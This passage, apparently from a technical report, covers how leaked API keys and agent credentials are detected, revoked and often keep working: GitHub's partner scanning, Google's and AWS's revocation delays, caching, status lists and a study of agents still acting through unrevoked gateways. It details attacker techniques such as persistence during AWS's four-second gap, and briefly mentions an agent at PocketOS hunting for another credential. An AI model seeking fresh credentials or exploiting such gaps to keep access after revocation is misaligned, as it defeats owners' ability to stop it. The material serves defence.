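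Because this company normally spent little, an alert set at twice its usual monthly bill would have gone off after about 13 minutes at the average rate of the theft, if the billing figures were up to date. The same rule would have been useless at METR, where large and irregular use was normal. A hard spending limit is safer because it caps the loss even if nobody reads the alert, but it would also stop the owner's legitimate work once the thief reached the limit.

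Thieves can also spend slowly enough to avoid attention. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool sold on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a budget cap and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The security company Bitsight, which found the tool, could not verify the seller's claim that it had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines. Bitsight expects criminals to trade stolen keys solely to run such scanners. A buyer with many keys could spend a little on each, so that every owner loses little and the bill looks normal. The owners' losses would then understate the harm, because the attacks target other organisations.

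Copying data progresses differently. The table compares the cost of model use, at METR's average rate, with what attackers achieved in the same amount of time in the other cases.

| Time | Model use at METR's average rate | What attackers did in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $3 | Amazon's visitor tested the decoy credentials and opened a second connection. |
| 5 minutes | $100 | The agent in Microsoft's case went from starting its search to taking data from a key vault. |
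| 12.7 minutes | $250 | Amazon's visitor completed 94 actions, including attempts to preserve its access. |
| 3 hours | $3,600 | In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access. |

The intrusions in the table began from different positions, but in all of them the attacker made serious progress before the equivalent bill for model use reached $4,000. Revoking a credential cannot bring back a database or the contents of a key vault once a thief has copied them. In the invented leak from the first section, automatic revocation by the issuer shortened the exposure window by two hours. At METR's rate, that would save up to $2,400 of model use, but it would not protect any of the data if a thief had found the token at once and finished copying in 13 minutes.

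Even a short revocation window can be too long for this kind of theft. Suppose the owner in Microsoft's case had revoked the client secret just as the agent began its search, but the service had kept accepting it for 16 minutes. The agent would still have reached the vault with 11 minutes to spare. A delay of that length would have cost METR $320, but it could lead to the theft of every secret another organisation stores.

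To protect the data itself, the owner or issuer has to learn of the leak and cancel the credential before an attacker finds it. Detection time therefore matters most here too, but the owner or issuer has to detect the leak, because detecting the misuse comes too late. An alert on unusual spending might have ended the METR theft within a day, but it would not have helped in Microsoft's case.

If the attacker has already been inside, how long derived credentials keep working matters most. Revoking the client secret would stop new sign-ins as that application, but every password and key copied from the vault would keep working until its issuer cancelled it or it expired. The owner has to replace everything the attacker could have read and find any scheduled jobs or SSH keys the attacker left behind, which may take days even if the intrusion lasted minutes.

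## How scanners find a leak and the issuer revokes the key

To revoke a leaked key before an attacker uses it, someone has to scan new public code as quickly as attackers do and report the key to a company that can act without waiting for the owner. GitHub does this through its partner programme, which reports leaked keys to the companies that issued them. GitHub says it has hundreds of partners, including AWS, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI.

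### From a public commit to a cancelled key

GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* describes how a company joins. For each kind of key, the company sends GitHub a name, a regular expression (a pattern that matches the key's format), a test account for generating sample keys, and the address of a server that will receive reports.

GitHub compares new public content with these patterns. Hutchings (2019), writing for GitHub, said the scan runs within seconds of a push (an upload of commits) or of a private repository becoming public. It also covers the text of issues, discussions, wikis and pull requests (proposed code changes), as well as public npm packages. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, owners of public repositories cannot change this scan's settings.

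When a pattern matches, GitHub sends the issuer a message with four fields: the key itself, its type, the address of the page where it appeared, and the kind of place, such as a commit or a comment. The issuer's server is open to the internet, so anyone could send it a false report. GitHub therefore signs each message with a private key and publishes the corresponding public key, which the issuer uses to check the signature. The issuer has to check the message exactly as it arrived, because even a change in spacing would make a genuine message fail the check.

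A valid signature proves that GitHub sent the report, but not that the text is a working key. The issuer checks the text against its own records, then decides whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub advises issuers to treat every secret it reports as public and compromised. Issuers can also tell GitHub which matches were real.

### Prefixes and checksums

A false match does not revoke anyone's key, because the issuer finds no such key in its records. But many false matches would waste the issuer's time, and each one sends some of a person's text to a company that has no use for it. Issuers can prevent most false matches by giving their keys a distinctive format.

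GitHub's older tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), which look the same as the hashes Git uses to label commits. In 2021 GitHub introduced tokens with a prefix, such as "ghp_" for a personal access token. Base64, a common way of writing random data as text, does not use the underscore, so a random Base64 string cannot contain the prefix. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the false positive rate to 0.5%.

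The last six characters of the new tokens are a checksum, a value calculated from the rest of the token. A scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string with the wrong ending, without consulting GitHub's database. The checksum has 32 bits, so the chance that a random string passes is:

*1 ÷ 2³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion*

The prefix and checksum leave room for only 30 random characters instead of 40, but GitHub now draws them from 62 letters and digits instead of 16. The new tokens are therefore harder to guess than the old ones:

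*30 × log₂ 62 ≈ 178.6 bits, compared with 40 × log₂ 16 = 160 bits*

A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the key's format. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and tested whether the matches worked. Their pattern for GitHub tokens matched any 40 hexadecimal characters and produced 1.9 million candidates, of which 119 worked, or about one in 16,000. Telegram's tokens have a more distinctive format (a number, a colon and a string of characters), and 186 of 219 candidates (85%) worked. Only 18% of the OpenAI candidates worked, because most of the others were well-formed keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced.

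A prefix is less useful if two companies choose the same one. Stripe and APIDeck both use "sk_live_", according to Semgrep's *Secrets Story*, so a scanner may attribute a key to the wrong service. Vercel, a web hosting company, says it added prefixes to its credentials when it began revoking leaked ones automatically.

### Revoke, restrict or warn

Issuers respond to the same report in different ways. Anthropic automatically deactivates the key to prevent abuse. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store, including keys that GitHub cannot report. OpenAI warns that a stolen key can lead to unauthorised charges and to activity that breaks its terms of service.

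Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, also disables leaked keys at once. Anyone with the key can send spam from the customer's domain, and Resend's *GitHub Secret Scanner* explains that rebuilding the domain's reputation with mailbox providers can take weeks. Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software, revokes a leaked token and notifies its owner and the organisation's administrators.

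Unkey, which manages API keys for developers, checks that a reported key is valid and emails its users, but does not disable the key. Unkey's *GitHub Secret Scanning* explains that the key stays active because customers' production systems have to keep running. The page's opening summary nevertheless promises "automatic revocation", so a customer who reads only that would wrongly assume that the key had stopped working. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, emails the user and the workspace owners so that they can rotate the key immediately, according to its *GitHub secret scanning*.

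Warning the owner instead of revoking the key keeps services running, but a thief can use the key until somebody reads the email and acts. When GitGuardian warned organisations about website certificates, fewer than 10% responded, which suggests that many owners will not act. Revocation is the safer default unless the outage would do more damage than a thief could. An issuer rarely knows enough about a customer's systems to judge that, which is an argument for letting customers choose in advance. Google Cloud, for example, has disabled leaked service account keys by default since June 2024 but lets customers opt out.

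AWS attaches a "quarantine" policy to the user whose key has leaked, which forbids certain actions but leaves the key working. AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources". An earlier version of the policy, reproduced in Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, blocks a thief from starting new servers or creating new users, but not from reading stored files. The policy therefore protects much better against thieves who run up a bill than against those who copy data.

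In August 2026 the security company Truffle Security tested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Some of the working keys may have been in quarantine, since a quarantined key still passes that test. The cloud economist Corey Quinn argues that a thief with a quarantined key can still run commands on existing servers, switch to other roles in the account and turn off the audit log. He bases this on the text of the quarantine policy, and nobody has demonstrated the attack.

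Among the model providers, Google has changed its practice most. Its API keys began as public identifiers for services such as Maps, and developers put them in web pages. Nearly 3,000 of these keys later gained access to Gemini without their owners' knowledge, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). Google responded by blocking Gemini access for keys it knew had leaked, Bitdefender reported in February 2026. It then introduced "auth keys", which work only with Gemini by default and which it acts on faster when they leak. Gemini has refused unrestricted keys of the older type since 19 June 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting any keys of that type by September.

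Other providers' keys may have less protection. GitHub (2025) added detectors for DeepSeek and Cohere keys in October 2025, but these appear to alert only the repository's own users, not the company that issued the key. If so, GitHub reported none of the 113,000 DeepSeek keys that GitGuardian counted in 2025 to DeepSeek through its partner programme.

### How fast the programme works

When OpenAI joined in 2021, GitHub said that the process, from scan to disabled key, "takes just a few seconds". The security researcher Andrzej Dyjak published decoy keys on GitHub, received an alert from GitGuardian's scanner within seven minutes, and saw the first attempt to use the AWS decoy after 11 minutes. In The Daily Swig's *Do you want to know a secret?*, a GitHub spokesperson responded that real AWS or Slack keys would have stopped working within seconds. The experiment could not test that claim,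 because no issuer could revoke the decoys.

Hercz appears to have published the only independent timing of an issuer's response, from a single test in March 2023. He put a real AWS key with very few permissions in a public repository. AWS attached the quarantine policy 67 seconds after publication. A stranger began using the key 13 seconds later, and AWS's email arrived 116 seconds after publication. Hercz thinks GitHub's report prompted the response, but AWS did not confirm this.

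AWS applied its quarantine policy before the stranger used the key, but this made little difference. Hercz reproduces a log entry in which the stranger tried to list the account's certificates. The policy does not forbid that action, and the attempt failed only because Hercz had never given the key permission for it. With an ordinary employee's key, the stranger might have been able to look around the account despite the quarantine.

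Hercz explains the stranger's arrival after 80 seconds by suggesting that attackers' tools watch new public commits constantly. This is more likely than each attacker searching GitHub once a day at a random time, since there would have to be more than 1,000 attackers for the average wait to be that short. An owner who relies on emailed warnings will almost always act too late to stop such a tool, and even an issuer that revokes keys automatically has only about a minute.

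Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a key from Anthropic, OpenAI or any other model provider, or a more recent test for AWS. If all these companies respond as AWS did in 2023, the programme is still much better than waiting for the owner. In the invented leak from the first section, it took 126 minutes to detect and report the token and decide to revoke it. At the speed Hercz measured, those steps would take about one minute.

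### Blocking a secret before publication

GitHub's push protection can also stop a secret from becoming public. It scans commits as a developer uploads them and refuses the upload if it recognises a secret. GitHub made this the default for public repositories in 2024 and has since blocked millions of secrets. It has also added keys for the model developer Mistral to the secrets it blocks (*Secret scanning coverage updates*, 2026).

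A false match does more harm here than in a report to an issuer, because it interrupts somebody's work. GitHub therefore blocks only the most recognisable formats, and often only their newest versions. A contributor who believes the block is a mistake can override it, and GitHub then records an alert in the repository. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, in public repositories push protection skips any upload larger than 50 megabytes, and the scan of a smaller one can time out. A coding agent that uploads an entire project at once could exceed these limits, although the ordinary scan still runs afterwards.

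When a secret is already public, its owner first needs to know whether it still works. A validity check tests this by trying the credential. In GitHub's example for one of its own tokens, a single request for the profile of the token's user shows whether the token is active, without changing anything. If the issuer supplies the information, GitHub also shows who owns the credential, when it was created, when it expires and which project it belongs to. A security engineer who doesn't know what revoking the key would break can then ask the owner, but the alert doesn't list the services that depend on the key.

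Coverage varies even within one company's credentials. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists five types of Anthropic credential that GitHub reports to Anthropic and blocks in uploads. GitHub can check whether ordinary API keys and administrators' keys are valid, but not service account keys, which many agents are likely to use.

### Private repositories

GitHub reports a secret to its issuer only when the secret appears in public (GitHub, 2026). In a private repository, it alerts the repository's administrators and the person who committed the secret, and only if the organisation pays for scanning and has switched it on. This is probably because strangers cannot read a key in a private repository, so revoking it automatically would cause an outage to prevent a theft that might never happen. The disadvantage is that issuers receive no reports of the secrets that GitGuardian found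 in nearly a third of internal repositories. If an intruder copies such a repository, the owner has to discover the theft and contact every issuer separately.

Owners can automate some of this work. A user who receives an alert about a GitHub token can report the token as compromised, and GitHub then revokes it as if it had leaked publicly. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) recommends first contacting the token's owner and considering a replacement, to avoid breaking anything. GitGuardian's software can look up a leaked Claude key in a company's Anthropic account and deactivate it. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* says this requires an administrator's key from the same organisation. The company can respond faster, but it has to store a more powerful credential in another vendor's product, where a thief might find it.

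### GitHub's public revocation interface

People also find GitHub tokens in places that GitHub does not scan, such as a website or a thief's collection of stolen data. In April 2025 GitHub (2025) opened an interface through which anyone can have such tokens revoked. At first it accepted only personal access tokens, but in March 2026 GitHub extended it to the tokens that users grant to apps, including refresh tokens. A thief who still held a working refresh token could use it to replace a revoked access token within seconds.

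The sender submits the actual tokens without logging in, and GitHub rejects requests from senders who identify themselves. Each request can contain up to 1,000 tokens, and the limit is 60 requests an hour, or 60,000 tokens, which is enough for a very large theft. The data stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack included 33,185 distinct secrets. Even if all of them had been GitHub tokens, a researcher could have submitted them in 34 requests.

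GitHub revokes every valid token it receives, immediately removes the token's access to any organisation, records the event in the owner's security log and emails the owner. It cannot reactivate a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one and install it wherever the old one was used. GitHub does not ask how the sender obtained the token, so someone who holds another person's token could have it revoked to cause an outage, although they could usually do more harm by using it.

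The interface accepts only the five types of GitHub credential listed in GitHub's *Revocation*. They do not include SSH keys or the tokens an app uses when it acts on its own behalf rather than a user's. An agent set up as an app may hold such a token.

Other issuers have slower ways to report a leak. AWS asks researchers to report exposed credentials by email, and Microsoft has a reporting portal, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. A finder who found all three of the coding agent's credentials could get the GitHub token revoked with one request, but would have to contact the model provider and the cloud provider separately and wait for a reply.

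### What scanning misses

GitHub's list contains 532 patterns, but many secrets fit none of them. A password can be any string of characters, so GitHub uses an AI model to look for passwords and cannot check whether they work. Private keys and database addresses that contain a password are easier to recognise, but usually have no outside issuer that could revoke them. An AWS key consists of an identifier and a secret, and GitHub raises an alert only if both appear in the same file. GitHub also recognises AWS's temporary credentials but does not report them to AWS. If the coding agent published its one-hour cloud token, the token would probably expire before anybody cancelled it.

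Websites expose keys that never appear in a code repository. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working credentials on nearly 10,000 sites, where they had been readable for an average of 12 months. Most were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles, the combined files that software generates when a developer publishes a site. If that software inserts the key, a scan of the original code will not find it.

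Of the working credentials, 181 were OpenAI keys. The researchers' data dates from September 2025 and may predate OpenAI's promise to disable keys on the public internet. Even under that promise, OpenAI can disable a key "immediately" only after finding it, and it had not found these.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the sites' owners. Within two weeks, half of the exposures had disappeared from the web pages, but the number of working credentials had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it. After nearly six months, 660 credentials still worked.

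Datasets and software images are another gap. Truffle Security found 8,482 distinct leaked AWS keys on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, more than it found in any other source. Logs from automated jobs can also contain credentials, but Akhigbe (2026) notes in *GitHub Secret Scanning Public Monitoring for Enterprises* that GitHub does not list them among the places it scans. Akhigbe works for StepSecurity, which sells a product that detects secrets in such logs.

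People paste keys into conversations with chatbots as well. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined a collection of conversations about programming and found 34 distinct API keys in users' messages, some of them still in use. Agents may also reveal keys when they write in public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that looked like API keys in text written by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format. The count includes anything with the right form, so some may have been examples or made up. GitHub doesn't scan chatbot conversations or Moltbook, so an issuer would have to search them for its own keys.

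Keys that thieves take directly from a machine or a running agent are the hardest to detect. Most thieves send stolen credentials to their own servers, Akhigbe notes, and scanners cannot see them there. Scanners could not see the METR key either. The Shai-Hulud 2 attackers were an exception, because they published what they stole in more than 21,000 new public GitHub repositories, where scanners could read it.

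## Why a revoked credential can keep working

An issuer can confirm a revocation before all its verifiers have received the change, and a thief can keep using the credential until they do. In published tests, this revocation window ranged from about four seconds at AWS to nearly 23 minutes at Google.

### Google's deleted keys

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials that the security vendor Aikido ran over two days. In each trial, Aikido created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted key kept working for nearly eight minutes in the shortest trial and nearly 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. Aikido repeated some checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

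Access did not end cleanly, because some of Google's servers rejected the key within seconds while others went on accepting it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Even 5% is enough for a thief who keeps trying. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%*

At five requests a second, 60 attempts take 12 seconds. If the key gives access to Gemini, the thief can use the successful requests to download files the owner has uploaded and conversations Google has cached.

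The longest window may exceed 23 minutes because Aikido limited its request rate to avoid burdening Google. A thief who sent more requests might have found a server that still accepted the key after all of Aikido's requests were failing.

Results also varied by region. In five further trials, the team sent requests at the same time from virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and South-East Asia. In the first, 82% of requests from the United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon cannot explain the pattern from outside Google, and notes that a machine in Singapore does not necessarily connect to servers in Singapore. An owner who tests a deleted key from one office could therefore see mostly refusals while a thief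 elsewhere still had access.

The delay depended on the type of credential. Keys for Google's Maps and BigQuery services had delays similar to those for Gemini keys. A newer kind of Gemini key stopped working after about one minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. At the pace of the agent on Amazon's decoy server, a thief could complete about 118 actions in the 16-minute window, seven in one minute and at most one in five seconds. Google can evidently revoke credentials quickly at its scale, which weakens the argument that a long delay is unavoidable.

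Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, the company considered the delay a known property of the system rather than a security fault. Aikido published its results on 21 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes, research shows*. The next day Google reopened the report as a "P0" bug, its most urgent category. Leon's article doesn't mention a later fix.

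For Gemini, Google's move to auth keys may have solved most of the problem. DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* reports that each auth key belongs to a service account and so identifies the caller. These appear to be the newer keys that stopped working after about a minute. If Google has completed the move as planned, the long window no longer affects Gemini, but it may still affect keys for other services.

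When an owner deletes a key, Google's console removes it from the list and displays the message that it "can no longer be used to make API requests", even though the key may still work. The owner cannot speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished. A traffic graph shows successful requests under the key that made them, but it groups refused requests from all deleted keys under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so a refused request could come from the thief or from a forgotten program that still uses some other old key. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion and to watch for successful requests in the meantime.

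The delay also undermines the common precaution of creating a key for one job and deleting it when the job ends. If a key can keep working for 23 minutes after deletion, one created for a one-minute task could work for 24 minutes.

### Four seconds at AWS

At AWS the delay is much shorter, but intruders can use it to keep their access permanently. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* describes a delay of about four seconds in IAM, the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. The delay affects key deletion and most other measures an owner might take, such as revoking sessions or attaching a policy that denies all actions.

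When the owner of an AWS account blocks access or deletes a key, anyone who inspects the account can see the change immediately, but AWS takes about four seconds to enforce it. During that gap, an intruder with enough rights could remove the block or use the deleted key to create a new one. In either case, the owner would believe that the intruder was gone. A person could not react within four seconds, but a program that checks for changes every second could.

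AWS has since stopped deleted keys from creating new ones, but the other gaps remained open when Agavriloae wrote. The recommended defence is to first apply a service control policy, a restriction the owner sets for a whole organisation from outside the affected account, and then delete keys and revoke sessions. Agavriloae says the policy blocks the intruder immediately. Even if it took a few seconds, an intruder confined to one account could not remove it, and so could not use the delay to gain lasting access.

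AWS checks a temporary credential's permissions on every request, as its documentation says, but it may use a copy of those permissions that is a few seconds out of date. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it.

How long a revoked credential keeps working is a poor measure of harm on its own. Google's older API keys identify a project for billing rather than a user, and a thief would mainly use one to read data or run up charges until it stopped working. An AWS key with administrator rights can change who has access, so four seconds may be enough for a thief to gain permanent access.

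### Copies, caches and signed tokens

Large services run on many servers around the world. To respond quickly, each server checks credentials against a nearby copy of the issuer's records. When an owner deletes a key, the issuer updates its main record, and the change then spreads to the copies. Engineers call this eventual consistency, because the copies eventually match but can differ while a change is spreading.

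The issuer could instead wait for every copy to confirm a deletion before reporting success, but then one broken server could delay every deletion. Or it could make every server check the main record on each request, but that would slow down all requests, and nobody could sign in if the main record became unreachable. Leon accepts eventual consistency for most cloud services but argues against it for authentication.

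Caches lengthen the delay. A server that has just confirmed that a key is valid often stores the answer for a fixed time so that it need not look the key up again. Suppose that 50 servers each keep such answers for five minutes, and that they last looked up a key at random moments. The average server accepts the key for another two and a half minutes after its revocation, but the last of the 50 accepts it for about:

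*5 × 50/51 ≈ 4.9 minutes*

If each server caches its answers for five minutes, a thief who tries all the servers can use a revoked key for almost the full five minutes. When one cache gets its answers from another, the delays can add up, so two five-minute caches in a row could keep a revoked key working for ten minutes. Layered caches might explain Google's long and uneven revocation window, although nobody outside Google can confirm this.

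Some verifiers check only the token itself and consult no record. The issuer writes the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Revocation does not change a token already issued, so these verifiers will accept it until it expires. The issuer could withdraw the signing key, but that would cancel the tokens of every customer who depends on it. The withdrawal may also take effect late, because verifiers often cache public keys.

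Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose signed tokens for groups of agents that pass tasks to one another. They concede that a token the receiver can validate entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. The remedy is a service that reports whether a token is still valid, but every check adds a network request. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases because most agents are online anyway.

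The usual design for agents' tools makes this problem more common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends that MCP servers leave authentication to a dedicated authorisation server, so that a company can manage its policies in one place. A revocation then has to travel from the system that issues credentials to the separate system that verifies them. An MCP server also has to prove its own identity to the service behind it, such as GitHub, often through custom code (South, 2025). If the server holds a separate GitHub credential for this purpose, revoking the agent's token leaves that credential valid.

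### Telling the issuer and asking the issuer

The internet standard for revocation requests, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, covers only the message to the issuer. A program that no longer needs a token sends it to a dedicated address, and the issuer cancels it. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program has to treat the token as still valid and try again later. A network failure that stops the request from reaching the issuer also leaves the token valid, so verifiers keep accepting it.

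The standard also requires the issuer to accept the request only from the program that received the token. This suits an agent that revokes its token after finishing a job. It is less useful against an agent that has gone wrong, because that agent may never send the request. The owner would then have to send it using the agent's login details or use another control that the issuer provides.

In OAuth token introspection, standardized in 2015 as RFC 7662, a verifier that receives a token sends it to the issuer, which replies that the token is active or inactive. A revocation can then take effect on the next request, unless the verifier reaches an outdated copy of the issuer's records.

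The cost is an extra exchange on every request. If 1,000 agents each send five requests a second to a service, the issuer has to answer 5,000 checks a second, and every request takes longer. The service can store each answer for a minute, which reduces the number of checks to about:

*1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 17 a second*

That is 300 times fewer, but a revoked token may now keep working for up to a minute. The operator can choose any point between these extremes, and that choice sets the length of the revocation window.

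When the verifier cannot reach the issuer, it must either refuse the token or accept it without confirming that it is still valid. Refusing ("failing closed") locks out every legitimate agent until the outage ends. Accepting ("failing open") keeps them working, but a thief who can overload the issuer or interrupt the connection can keep using a revoked token. A compromise is to accept only tokens that the issuer confirmed recently, so that a revoked token stops working once the verifier's stored confirmation expires.

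An operator can also choose which requests to accept during an outage by the type of action. For example, a verifier might accept requests to read documentation and refuse requests to delete data. At PocketOS, refusing a request during an outage would have harmed the company far less than losing its database did. Sorting requests this way works only if the verifier can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, which is difficult when a service offers a general-purpose tool such as a command line.

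### Published status lists

With a status list, the issuer publishes the state of all its tokens in one file, and verifiers download it from time to time. In the Token Status List, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), each token contains the address of a list and a position in it. A single bit at that position can show whether the token is valid or revoked. A list for one million tokens takes up:

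*1,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 125,000 bytes*

Compression usually shrinks the status list further, because most of its bits are the same. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended, which would support the reversible state that Surapani and colleagues propose for agents under investigation.

A status list puts much less load on the issuer than introspection, because verifiers can check any number of requests against one download. It also protects privacy, because the issuer does not see each use of a token. But if the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and verifiers keep each copy for five minutes, a revoked token can work for up to ten minutes.

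A short network failure may have no visible effect, because verifiers keep using the copy of the token status information they already have. They still accept any token that the issuer revoked after producing that copy, so a thief can keep using a stolen one. Once the copy expires, verifiers can't check any token's status, and the IETF design recommends refusing the token, which would block legitimate agents too.

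### Pushed signals

An issuer can also send verifiers a message as soon as it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, including one for the end of a session. The sender either pushes each event to the receiver or keeps it until the receiver polls for new ones.

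Pushed events don't slow ordinary requests, and they can arrive within seconds. Microsoft uses the same idea in its continuous access evaluation, where its identity service notifies services such as email that a user's access has ended. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Because it can cancel tokens early, it lets them last up to 28 hours instead of roughly one. Users renew their tokens less often, but if a signal fails to arrive, a stolen token may keep working for a day rather than an hour.

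The main weakness of this approach is that messages can be lost. A verifier that has received no events cannot distinguish between an issuer that has revoked nothing and a failed connection. It will keep accepting a revoked token unless the operator has set it to refuse requests after a period without messages. A verifier that polls can detect that its request has failed and start refusing tokens, but it receives news of a revocation only at the next poll.

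Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested both pushing and polling in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using gateways, servers that check an agent's authority before passing its request to a tool. When a gateway relied on polling, it accepted requests until its receiver collected the revocation event, and then refused all 225 test calls. But polling could not recover a pushed event that was lost after the receiver acknowledged it, because the sender had already marked the event as delivered and no longer held it for collection.

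Additional delivery routes reduce the number of calls that gateways let through after a credential is revoked, but they require more messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways while suppressing some of the messages to them. At 20% suppression, a design that added an independent repair route to pushed messages let through an average of 0.9 calls per gateway after revocation, compared with 50.5 for gateways that polled a log of revocations. At 50% suppression, the repair design still let through only 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, compared with six for log polling. This exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

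Another proposal, the Global Token Revocation draft, would let an authorised system send an issuer a request to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. A company's login provider could send this request to every service that an employee's agents use. For the coding agent in the first section, this would replace separate procedures at three issuers, if all three adopted the draft. If a request doesn't get through, the sender receives no confirmation and can try again, but verifiers still accept the tokens in the meantime.

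The draft treats accepting a request and completing the revocation as separate events, and the issuer may send a second notice when it has finished. Liu and colleagues observe that this second notice covers only what the issuer itself does, which is cancel its tokens and require the user to log in again. It does not include confirmation from the servers that check the tokens.

### Why a receipt does not prove that access has ended

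Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender puts a message in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the credential and confirms that it has done so.
6. Nobody makes a change through those gateways during a set period of observation.

An owner who sees a success message usually has evidence of one of the first four stages. The researchers prove that this evidence alone can never be enough to show that a revocation is complete. Their proof compares two revocations with identical records up to the point where the receiver stores the message. In one, every gateway then gets the update, while in the other, the connection to one gateway fails and an agent uses that gateway to change a file. Anyone who sees only the identical records must reach the same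 verdict on both, so a verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second case.

The researchers set up 16 servers at AWS to show the failure in practice. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which passed them on to four gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file store and a database. The researchers prepared 225 calls, each of which would create a file or add a database row, and sent them after ending the agent's session. When every connection worked, the gateways refused all 225.

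The team then blocked the traffic between one receiver and its four gateways and left everything else running. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so Keycloak's records showed a successful delivery. But the four gateways accepted all 112 calls they received, and every call changed a file or the database. After the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused everything again. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of 16 servers.

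About half the calls succeeded because the researchers cut off four of the eight gateways. That figure does not show how often such faults occur in real companies, which nobody has measured. The researchers also wrote the receivers and gateways. They found the same gap when an independent product decided whether to allow each call, but they deliberately created the faults in all the tests.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent, which chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and attempted ten tasks twice under each condition. They revoked the agent's authority after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, 17 of the 20 runs made further calls, and all 31 of those calls failed. When it did not reach them, 18 runs made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes to files and data. Those 18 runs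 averaged about 19 further calls each, compared with fewer than two in the runs that kept calling when the gateways refused.

This agent evidently gave up quickly when it was refused. A stronger model might not, since the agent at PocketOS reacted to a credential problem by looking for another credential. The test agent also completed few of its tasks, so the number of changes is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do with the same access.

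The researchers' remedy is a monitor that declares a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate records from the file store and database show no further changes. If a change occurs, it still counts in the verdict even if the gateway later confirms the revocation. Only one of eight test cases was a completed revocation, and the monitor judged all eight correctly. A rule that relied on the receiver's stored message wrongly declared the other seven complete, and one that relied on the gateways' confirmations wrongly declared five complete. The researchers designed these cases themselves, so the figures illustrate how the rules differ but do not estimate error rates in use.

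This kind of monitor took 3.8 seconds to record confirmations from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds to record the outcomes of 10,000 calls. A larger difficulty is that the owner has to list the gateways in advance, so the monitor will miss any gateway left off the list and any service that the agent reaches directly with a copied key. It also does not address what happens to jobs that a service accepted before the revocation.

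Most owners have no such monitor and can only try the old credential to see whether it fails. A single refusal proves little when servers receive the change at different times. In the Google trial where 5% of requests succeeded after a minute, ten attempts would all have failed with a probability of:

*0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%*

An owner who tested the revoked credential ten times and then declared the incident over would have been wrong more than half the time. A better test is to send harmless requests from several regions for longer than the longest known period that a credential keeps working after revocation.

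Until such a test is finished, the owner has to decide what the agent may do. Liu and colleagues do not recommend one policy for every case, but for work that could cause serious damage, they suggest pausing new calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, checking each call with the issuer, or ending the affected part of the task.

### The precedent of web certificates

Browser developers have faced the same choices for decades. Certificate authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, and later also answered online queries about individual ones. But their servers sometimes failed or responded slowly, and a browser that refused every certificate it could not check would have blocked working websites. Most browsers therefore accepted a certificate when they received no answer.

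This made the check unreliable when it mattered most. To impersonate a site with a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then also block the query, so the browser accepts the revoked certificate. When authorities revoked the exposed certificates that GitGuardian and Google had reported, they therefore protected only visitors whose browsers learned of the revocation through a route the attacker could not block.

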